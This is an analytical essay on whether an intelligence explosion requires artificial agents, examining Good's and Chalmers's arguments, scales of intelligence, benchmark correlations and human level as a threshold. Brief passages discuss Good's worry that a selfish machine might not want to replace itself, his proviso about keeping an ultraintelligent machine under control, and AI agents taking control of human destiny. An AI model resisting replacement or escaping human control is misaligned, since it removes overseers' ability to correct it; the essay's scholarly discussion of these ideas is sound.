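# Does an Intelligence Explosion Need Artificial Agents?

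## The argument and where artificial intelligence enters it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and most people who write about it have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Once people build a machine better than they are at designing machines, that machine will supposedly design an even better one, and before long machines will be far more intelligent than any person. This event is also commonly called "the singularity", although writers use that word for several other things.

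The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among the dangers.

In the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, humans mark the point on a scale of intelligence that machines must pass, and a machine makes the improvements. In many versions that machine is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by choosing its own actions. Whether an explosion requires all of these elements is a separate question from whether one is likely.

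### Good's argument

The usually quoted version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

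Good establishes only that the machine designs better than people do, not that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. The machine's best design is better than people's best design, and therefore better than the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, provided that every machine does what it is capable of.

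Good's definition is also broader than his argument requires. An ultraintelligent machine has to be better than the cleverest person at everything, including poetry and diplomacy, but the loop requires only that it be better at designing machines.

Good had worked towards the argument for some years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces the mechanism to a paper he wrote in 1959. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how it might work in practice. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more money they would get one with that of a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more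 economical one.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

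1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

So there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon" he means within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as if people decide against building AI+, or if an AI+ sees no advantage in creating a successor. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle. He avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

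Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Two years later, in a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how easily it evolves, so that species' own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily.

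The extension premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making an emulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Chalmers considers programming, machine learning and artificial evolution more promising, since engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. He adds that emulated brains could still help in finding an extendible method.

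Up to this point, people can do all the work of building the AI and extending the method that produced it. The machine takes over the work of improvement only in the amplification premise, which restates Good's step.

Chalmers presents that step as a sequence. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its creator, which may be human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. If every system in the sequence can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times, because endless small steps might otherwise never add up to the required distance. The sequence relies on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent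 systems.

The eventual increase in intelligence depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But returns might diminish in the way Chalmers himself describes, so that a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep rising but never exceed about 1.21 times its starting level. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who saw only that first step could not tell which one was under way.

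The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Chalmers does not require it to hold everywhere, only for one class of systems and perhaps a hundred steps. He defends it by saying that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is weak support, because the comparison is between people facing the same problems, whereas each designer in the sequence has to improve on a better system than its predecessor did. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, bases his case against an explosion largely on doubts about sustained growth. In the later reply, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend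 largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on them.

The argument relies on a scale of intelligence much earlier, in its definitions. "AI", "AI+", "AI++" and δ make sense only if humans, machines and mice can be compared on a single property. Chalmers admits this and restates the argument in terms of particular abilities such as programming.

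### What grows

Writers on the subject often treat three separate questions as one: what quantity grows, what drives the growth, and whether an artificial driver has to be an agent with goals. Answering one of them does not settle the others.

Intelligence is only one candidate for the quantity that grows, and Chalmers separates it from speed using an argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years. Physics rules out the infinities, though Chalmers doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

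A mind that only runs faster may not count as more intelligent. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would produce one human insight. In practice, however, greater speed is hard to distinguish from greater intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years, and grants that it would be many levels beyond any human even if its methods of thought were no better than theirs.

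The word "singularity" has added to the confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its uses into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

- **Accelerating change**, which he associates with Ray Kurzweil, is the view that technology feeds on itself and so changes ever faster. The strong version adds that the curves are smooth enough for people to predict when particular inventions will arrive.
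- **The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will be different in kind. In the strong version it is wholly unpredictable, because nobody can foresee the choices of a mind cleverer than their own.
- **The intelligence explosion** is Good's school and Yudkowsky's own. Minds produce technology, so a technology that improves minds closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

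Yudkowsky thinks the moderate claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will not speed up once better minds are in charge of it.

Only Good's school needs intelligence to be both the thing that grows and the cause of the growth. In the accelerating change school, technology in general is what grows. In this loose sense, nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of materials and devices with atomic precision) could bring about a singularity, and some writers use the word that way. If nanotechnology transformed society within a few years, the change would be rapid and hard to foresee even if nobody had become more intelligent.

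Vinge refused to use the word in that way. He had read the nanotechnology literature and thought its prospects spectacular, but for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans adapt far faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and he expected superhuman minds to outpace humans by a similar margin, making human models of the future useless. Without such minds, he foresaw a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the result would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress. That end of progress is a forecast, which his choice of word doesn't settle, and growth without smarter minds might continue for longer than he thought.

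### What does the improving

Having insisted on superhuman intelligence, Vinge was relaxed about where it came from. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

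Only the first route is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge grouped the networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He expected superhuman intelligence by one route or another between 2005 and 2030. He tied the first three routes to progress in computer hardware, and in another printing of the essay he added that the biological route also depends on it, indirectly.

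An intelligence explosion requires a superhuman mind to produce a better one, but nothing in the argument restricts that step to machines. Yudkowsky illustrates the explosion with people who have brain–computer interfaces and use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. Good also considered a human route, writing in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", although he thought there was probably no ceiling.

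The term "AI+" suggests a computer, but Chalmers stipulates that people with brain implants, or with minds extended by technology, count as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one is an AI+. He accepts that enhanced brains could start an explosion by finding further enhancements, but suspects they would be a first stage at best, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. This is a reason to expect computers to outpace enhanced brains, but it does not show that only computers could produce an explosion.

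The form of the argument depends little on machines. Chalmers recounts a discussion at Berkeley in which a teacher in the audience suggested defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people will believe this, and Chalmers's explanation is that nobody knows how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. These are doubts about the extension premise and the proportionality thesis, and machine designers have to answer them too. If they can do so where teachers cannot, it is because of facts about software that are not part of the argument.

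### Whether the driver must be an agent

Even if the driver of an intelligence explosion is artificial, it need not be an agent. Good's 1965 definition refers only to a machine. Thorstad, by contrast, defines the singularity hypothesis as a claim about "self-improving artificial agents" that would, within a short time, become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an ordinary person. On his account, the agents' general intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, resulting in a break in human history. If "agent" is meant in the full sense, his definition requires these systems to have goals. It also requires them to literally improve themselves, whereas Good's machine designs other machines.

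Thorstad does not argue for the word "agents", and he uses it interchangeably with "machines" and "artificial systems", so he may not have meant much by it. But the word matters when he describes a break in history that comes when artificial agents are firmly in control of human destiny. A system with no goals could hardly control anyone's destiny. Still, this account of who ends up in charge does not show that the systems doing the design work during the earlier growth had goals of their own.

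An intelligence explosion does require someone or something to want the next machine. Chalmers's premises concern capacities, and he assumes that those who have a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are favourable. In Good's 1962 sketch, people supply the motive by asking the machine for a better design. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That worry applies only to a machine that has wishes, not to one that merely answers design questions, though the latter does nothing until somebody asks.

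Chalmers and Thorstad leave out the end of Good's famous passage, where he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes the proviso and dismisses it, saying that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His analogy relies on animals, which all have goals of their own, so it assumes that the machine would have them too, which is the point in dispute.

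Chalmers briefly but more seriously considers the alternative of an AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He is unsure whether this is feasible, and he expects it to be unstable because somebody will eventually build AI with humanlike cognitive capacities, if only by emulating a brain. He adds that systems without goals would be limited and that any explosion involving them would be "correspondingly limited". From then on he assumes that AI systems have goals and preferences, while conceding that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. He does not explain why a lack of goals should make a system worse at designing AI, which is the only ability the loop requires.

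## Human intelligence as the scale of measurement

Chalmers's definitions place mice, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and AI+ must exceed the most intelligent human on it. Some critics doubt that people can construct such a scale fairly, and others deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Even if it can, how fast an intelligence explosion appears to be depends on how far apart someone places different levels of intelligence on the scale.

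### Measures made by people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) is sceptical about the singularity in general, but Chalmers finds only one concrete objection in it. Dennett argues that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what they wanted to measure. For example, people find long multiplication hard and recognising a face easy, so their measure could rate a pocket calculator highly and give the brain no credit for vision, which is a much larger feat.

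Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument may still hold with a less human-centred measure. He thought Dennett had given no reason to deny any of its premises.

That last claim needs more support. The proportionality thesis relates a system's intelligence to its ability to design other systems, so its truth depends on how intelligence is measured. If the measure mostly tracks skills that people happen to find impressive, a machine could score much higher on it without getting better at designing machines. The reply shows that the conclusion would be important if it were true, but doesn't defend the step leading to that conclusion against this objection.

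### One line or many

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but no measure exists for doing so. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less capable in other ways. Kelly pictures minds scattered through a space of many dimensions, with humans in a corner. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas treat intelligence as something that arises between minds, which would make individual minds even harder to rank.

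Kelly is right about the squirrel, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A system that beat every person at every mental task would be smarter than humans however anyone weighted the dimensions of intelligence, so the comparison doesn't require a single number. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create "a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which assumes that one mind can be greater than another.

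Distances are harder to define when intelligence has many dimensions. If a machine is ahead of people by 5% on some dimensions and a thousandfold on others, its overall lead is undefined until someone chooses weights. So Kelly's objection need not rule out AI+, at least in Good's demanding sense, but it is a more serious problem for AI++, whose definition compares two distances, and for δ, the gap between one generation and the next.

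Kelly also doubts that anyone will build a machine that is better at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But these trade-offs are tightest when the designer's resources are fixed. A designer with ten times the computing power could improve on many dimensions at once. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the best scores rose between 2020 and 2025 on every major benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) he examined.

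### Where to put the marks

When Kelly wrote his essay, he found "zero evidence" that artificial intelligence was growing exponentially; only the resources going into it were. He put this to Kurzweil, who answered that AI advances by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more complexity. Whether that is exponential growth depends on whether one counts the levels or the complexity.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Suppose five successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test. The score doubles every generation, which looks like the start of an explosion. A second tester reports the base-2 logarithms of the same scores, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and now the machines seem to improve at a slow, steady rate. Both testers rank the machines in the same order, so we can't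 tell from the order alone which scale is right.

This problem, which Walsh calls a quibble, is serious for an argument that treats superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence. A line of machines that goes from 1,024 to 102,400 has become a hundred times more intelligent, but on the logarithmic scale it has gone from 10 to about 16.6, an increase of two-thirds. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that fit intuitive ideas of intelligence well enough, and Walsh similarly assumes "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Those intuitions come largely from comparing people with one another and with a few animals, so Dennett's worry applies here too.

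Claims that intelligence would become infinite in a finite time depend less on the choice of scale. Walsh distinguishes exponential growth, which is finite at every moment, from a function such as 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1. Taking logarithms does not remove that infinity. The version of Solomonoff's argument in which intelligence passes every finite level would therefore have the same conclusion on either scale. Many proponents, however, claim only exponential growth, which does depend on the scale.

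### The argument without intelligence

Early in his 2010 paper, Chalmers promises a version of the argument that does not assume there is such a thing as intelligence, and he gives it after presenting the main argument. It uses only cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities that one can compare between systems. It has three assumptions:

1. There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. Increases in G go along with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have G.
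2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. G is correlated with some other capacity, H, that people care about. A large enough increase in G always produces at least a small increase in H.

It follows that, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

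The first two assumptions repeat Good's step with G in place of intelligence. The definition of a self-amplifying capacity includes the proportionality thesis.

The restatement deals with most of Kelly's objection, since nobody has to rank a squirrel against an octopus, or a machine against a person in every respect. It also helps with Dennett's, because although people chose to care about programming, whether a program works doesn't depend on human taste. Walsh's point still applies. In Chalmers's formal version, a numbering of G can count as a measure of the capacity if it puts systems in the right order, although he adds that one might ask for more. But the first assumption compares ratios, which change whenever someone renumbers the scale.

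### How strong the correlation has to be

Chalmers lists some capacities people care about, such as doing science or philosophy, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about peace, and being happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves. They will explode only if they increase along with something that does, which he thinks is more plausible for science than for happiness.

His third assumption is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that G "loosely tracks" H. This means that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. He sets no limit on how high that level of G may be.

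In this example, G is programming ability and H is the number of effective new treatments for disease that a system finds each year. G is scaled to 1 for the best human programmer, and H to 1 for the best human research team. G rises by 10% a generation, with one generation a month. The table shows three ways H might depend on G. The numbers are invented.

| How treatments (H) depend on programming (G) | H after 49 generations, when G is about 107 | Time until H reaches 100 |
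|---|---|---|
| Strongly: H rises in step with G | 107 | 49 generations, about 4 years |
| Weakly: every tenfold rise in G adds 1 to H | 3 | 2,392 generations, about 200 years |
| Up to a limit: H = 2 − 1/G | 1.99 | Never |

The limited case fails Chalmers's third assumption, because H never exceeds 2. The weak case satisfies all three assumptions, yet four years of explosive progress in programming would only triple the rate of medical discovery. A hundredfold increase would take two centuries, not the decades Chalmers has in mind. For the conclusion to matter, H has to rise steeply with G within the range of G that machines can reach.

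The example also suggests a way to avoid the problem Walsh raises, which is to count treatments or years, since nobody can sensibly replace those units with their logarithms. Someone could renumber programming ability in any way, and the first row would still take four years and the second about two hundred.

Medicine could easily resemble the second or third row. Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet and have to come from experiments on living things. Better programming might greatly speed up the analysis while barely speeding up the experiments.

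Chalmers makes his third assumption easier to satisfy in two ways. First, the correlation need only hold within one type of system, such as machines with a particular architecture. Second, G need only correlate with the ability to create systems with H, not with H itself. A machine that knows no medicine might still write a program that is good at it. This helps if medical skill is in short supply, but less if experiments are.

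Chalmers calls the amount of correlation an open question and suspects that there will be enough to make any explosion interesting. After an earlier talk by Chalmers, a critic on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that the burden of proof lies on the person who makes a novel claim. The complaint is fair here, since he offers only a suspicion. He accepts in his paper that proponents have to make the case that no such obstacle exists.

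### A scale with no humans in it

Chalmers's restatement avoids a general scale of intelligence. Another response to Dennett is to build one that does not refer to humans. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in 2007 and called it universal intelligence. They imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer program could generate, from trivial guessing games upwards. In each one the agent collects a total reward between 0 and 1. Its universal intelligence Υ is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect:

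Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. No term in the formula refers to people, and it applies to a mouse as well as to a machine.

In practice, nobody can work out the exact score of a person, a mouse or a language model, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. Researchers can estimate the score by testing an agent on a random sample of short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher. A high score is also weak evidence that a system can cure diseases or design computer chips.

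The scale is also poorly suited to describing a hundredfold increase in intelligence. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no score can exceed 1. If the most intelligent human scores above 0.01, nothing could score a hundred times as high.

Legg and Hutter also define their measure only for agents. They count anything that responds to its observations with actions as an agent, so a system that answers questions can qualify without having goals. But the score depends on how much reward the system collects. A system that is excellent at designing AI but does not act to earn reward in other environments could therefore score poorly.

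### Human hours and index points

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is how long a task takes for people when the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

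METR's unit, the time a task takes a person, is about as anthropocentric as a unit can be. Chalmers's reply to Dennett works well here, because people care about hours of skilled work and pay for them. But human time is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes hours, while a computer does it almost instantly. A task set with a lot of arithmetic would give computers enormous time horizons, so the result depends on which tasks METR includes, as Kelly would expect. The unit also can't be used for tasks that no person can complete, since there is no human time to measure.

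METR has reported time horizons that double at fairly regular intervals, which is the kind of evidence Kelly could not find. These doublings form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Hours are a meaningful unit, since an employer would notice the difference between one hour of work and two. But a two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as difficult as a one-hour task. It may be two one-hour tasks in a row, in which case the model mainly has to avoid mistakes for longer.

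The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, its Capabilities Index. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ho and colleagues' method for building such a scale placed 179 AI models on one line using 38 benchmarks. The method assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A system's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Old and new systems that never took the same test can still be compared through other systems that took both of their tests.

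Epoch's index doesn't measure capability in human units, although people wrote its benchmarks. It also has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every system's score would change nothing that matters. It therefore makes no sense to say that one system is 10% more capable than another, and stating Chalmers's proportionality thesis in index points requires choosing a zero first. A steady gain in points on Epoch's index and a steady doubling of METR's horizon could describe the same progress.

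Other researchers compare AI systems with samples of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring each system on ten cognitive faculties and comparing the results with the distribution of human scores. "Human level" could then mean the human median on all ten faculties or the 99th percentile on all ten. A system could reach the first long before the second, so the term covers a wide range even when the test is fixed. Percentiles also can't distinguish a system slightly better than the best person tested from one that is far better.

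### Whether AI abilities rise together

Using an index assumes that one number can summarize most of what there is to know about a system. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, as Krakauer notes. Chalmers warned that abilities that are correlated in humans need not be correlated in machines.

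So far they mostly do. Zhu took a public leaderboard from July 2026 and analysed the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks he used. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate group. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The second result only partly confirms the first, because both studies took their data from the same company, Artificial Analysis.

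Some of the correlation comes from progress over time. Newer models generally do better than older ones on every test, so scores on any two tests tend to rise together. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Krakauer made a similar correction on 19 models and five benchmarks, and the main factor's share of total variation fell from 90% to 77%. A strong general factor remains in both cases.

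But a single number loses some information. Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, and three factors did modestly better than one, both on the work-like tests and on the remaining eight. This was true for the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but one factor did better for methods based on decision trees.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning, but it is too early to say that it has. On four benchmarks, the factor's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a second factor. When he added the models one at a time to a growing pool, the share never dropped below 90%. By the later period, scores on some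 of the older tests were also close to the maximum, and a test that every model nearly aces will correlate weakly with other tests whatever the models are like.

Other studies describe AI abilities as highly uneven, but uneven abilities can still rise together. If one model scores 90 on language and 30 on planning, and a better model scores 95 and 35, both abilities have improved and both models are still lopsided. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The systems it tested had profiles of similar shape at different overall levels, with language and memory for facts among their strengths and action planning among their weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which borrows ten domains from the study of human intelligence, also reports a "jagged" profile and warns that strengths in one area can hide weaknesses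 in another. For example, looking up documents can hide an inability to retain new information.

Correlations between abilities in existing models are only indirect evidence for Chalmers's third assumption, which requires H to rise when G does, including in a series of machines that concentrate on improving G. Companies try to raise their models' scores on many tests at once and train those models on much of the same text. Krakauer points out that both practices can produce positive correlations without any shared underlying ability. A more direct test would be to improve only a model's programming ability and see which other abilities improved too.

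There are already signs that some would not. *BenchScope* (2026), which covers 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 models, looks for pairs of benchmarks that become negatively correlated under particular conditions. It also cites work in which models fine-tuned for stronger reasoning produced harmful output more often.

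## Human level as the point where growth takes off

Defenders of the intelligence explosion usually treat human level as a threshold. In their view, progress is gradual while people improve the machines, then speeds up once the machines pass human level and take over that work. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) calls this second stage an "intelligence ratchet", in which any AI above a certain level leads inexorably to more intelligent ones.

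Human level is the threshold in this argument because humans are the first designers. While a machine is worse at design than the people who built it, they are still the best source of the next machine. Once it is better at design than they are, Good's step applies, and it can design something better than itself. If dolphins had built the first computers, the threshold would be dolphin level. So the machine has to be better at design than its designers, which is not quite the same as being more intelligent than a human.

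### Whether human level is special

Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is a tipping point. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence isn't special either. This history isn't much of an argument against the threshold, because human level matters here only as the level of the people who now do AI research.

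His second objection is better. Defenders sometimes say that humans are the only creatures intelligent enough to design new intelligence, which will then escape the slow pace of reproduction and evolution. Walsh answers that this argument assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that people are clever enough to build a machine that could start an explosion. They may not be, or they may be able to build a superhuman machine that still isn't clever enough to start one.

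The charge of circularity does not apply to Chalmers, who argues separately that people can build AI and then AI+. Walsh also concedes much of the point, since he predicted in the same article that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away. But his last possibility is serious, because Good's step shows that the next machine can be better, but not how much better or how long the work will take. Machines could therefore pass the threshold without growth taking off. For example, if each machine needs 20 years to design a successor that is 1% more capable, capability doubles after 70 generations, or about 1,400 years.

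There may still be some level of ability beyond which growth takes off, as Walsh allows, but it need not be human level. It could be lower, if a machine that can't hold a conversation turns out to be very good at designing learning algorithms, or far higher, if improvements are so hard to find that only a vastly superhuman designer finds them quickly.

The relevant ability is also narrower than intelligence. Walsh points out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made the improvements to their learning algorithms. The networks weren't built to design algorithms, so they are weak evidence about systems that are. But they show that a machine can get much better at one task without getting any closer to the threshold.

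One way to define the threshold is by a job. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development by themselves, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to testing and refining new systems. Some analysts expect such systems to set off a runaway loop. Such a system could still be worse than most people at diplomacy.

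### Which human

Walsh also asks which human a machine has to surpass, the average one or the cleverest who ever lived. Writers disagree. Chalmers compares AI with the average human and AI+ with the cleverest, while Thorstad measures from the average. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, requires an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) start with human-level AI and end with systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole".

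The choice between individuals would matter little if people were all much alike. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that they are in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued in an essay that if brains determined problem-solving ability, people with extraordinary IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. MIRI answers that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and that humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. The smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans would never walk on the Moon.

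MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and after three days played far better than any person. If machines cross the whole human range that quickly, it hardly matters where in the range the threshold lies. But the three days include only that one program's training, not the time people spent designing it and its predecessors.

A larger problem is that thousands of people design an advanced AI system together, using computers, published papers and one another's software. In Chalmers's version of Good's step, the machine's best design has to be better than people's best design. A machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest person counts as AI+, but it may be a much worse designer than the community that built it. In that case the argument gives no reason to think the machine could build a better one without help.

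### Humanity as the yardstick

The roboticist Tony Prescott (2013), in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, proposes comparing AI with humanity as a whole. He thinks most writers compare it with an average human and cites Chalmers as an example, but Chalmers's AI+ must surpass the most intelligent human. This mistake about Chalmers makes little difference to Prescott's argument. Raw human brain power has hardly changed in about 100,000 years, so machines could well overtake any individual's. But people have used external symbols to store and share knowledge since at least the Upper Palaeolithic, more than 10,000 years ago. Prescott lists red ochre, papyrus, the abacus and the telephone among the forerunners of the computer. Such tools helped produce a larger, longer-lived and better educated population, which then produced more tools.

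Prescott calls the result enhanced collective intelligence, or ECI, and thinks it is already in runaway growth. AI is one of its tools, so any advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that made it. In his shorthand, "AI+ implies ECI+", and AI++ implies ECI++. AI is unlikely to outpace humanity by this measure, because ECI rises whenever AI improves.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a related distinction between "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. Techne also varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could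 therefore control AI.

Whether the human range is narrow or wide thus depends on what one measures, since MIRI's tiny dot represents brains without their tools. But machines could cross even a wide range quickly if they improved fast enough. Suppose the most capable person, tools included, is 1,000 times as capable as the least. A machine whose ability doubled every two years would need about 20 years to cross that range. If its ability doubled every four months, it would need a little over three years.

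### What culture contributes

Levy uses two Arctic expeditions to explain why an individual mind is a poor measure of what people can do. In 1846, two British ships became stuck in sea ice at King William Island. The crews were well prepared, and the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every member of the expedition died. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed. Levy concludes that no individual is clever enough to invent all the clothing, snow houses and hunting methods that the Inuit had developed over generations.

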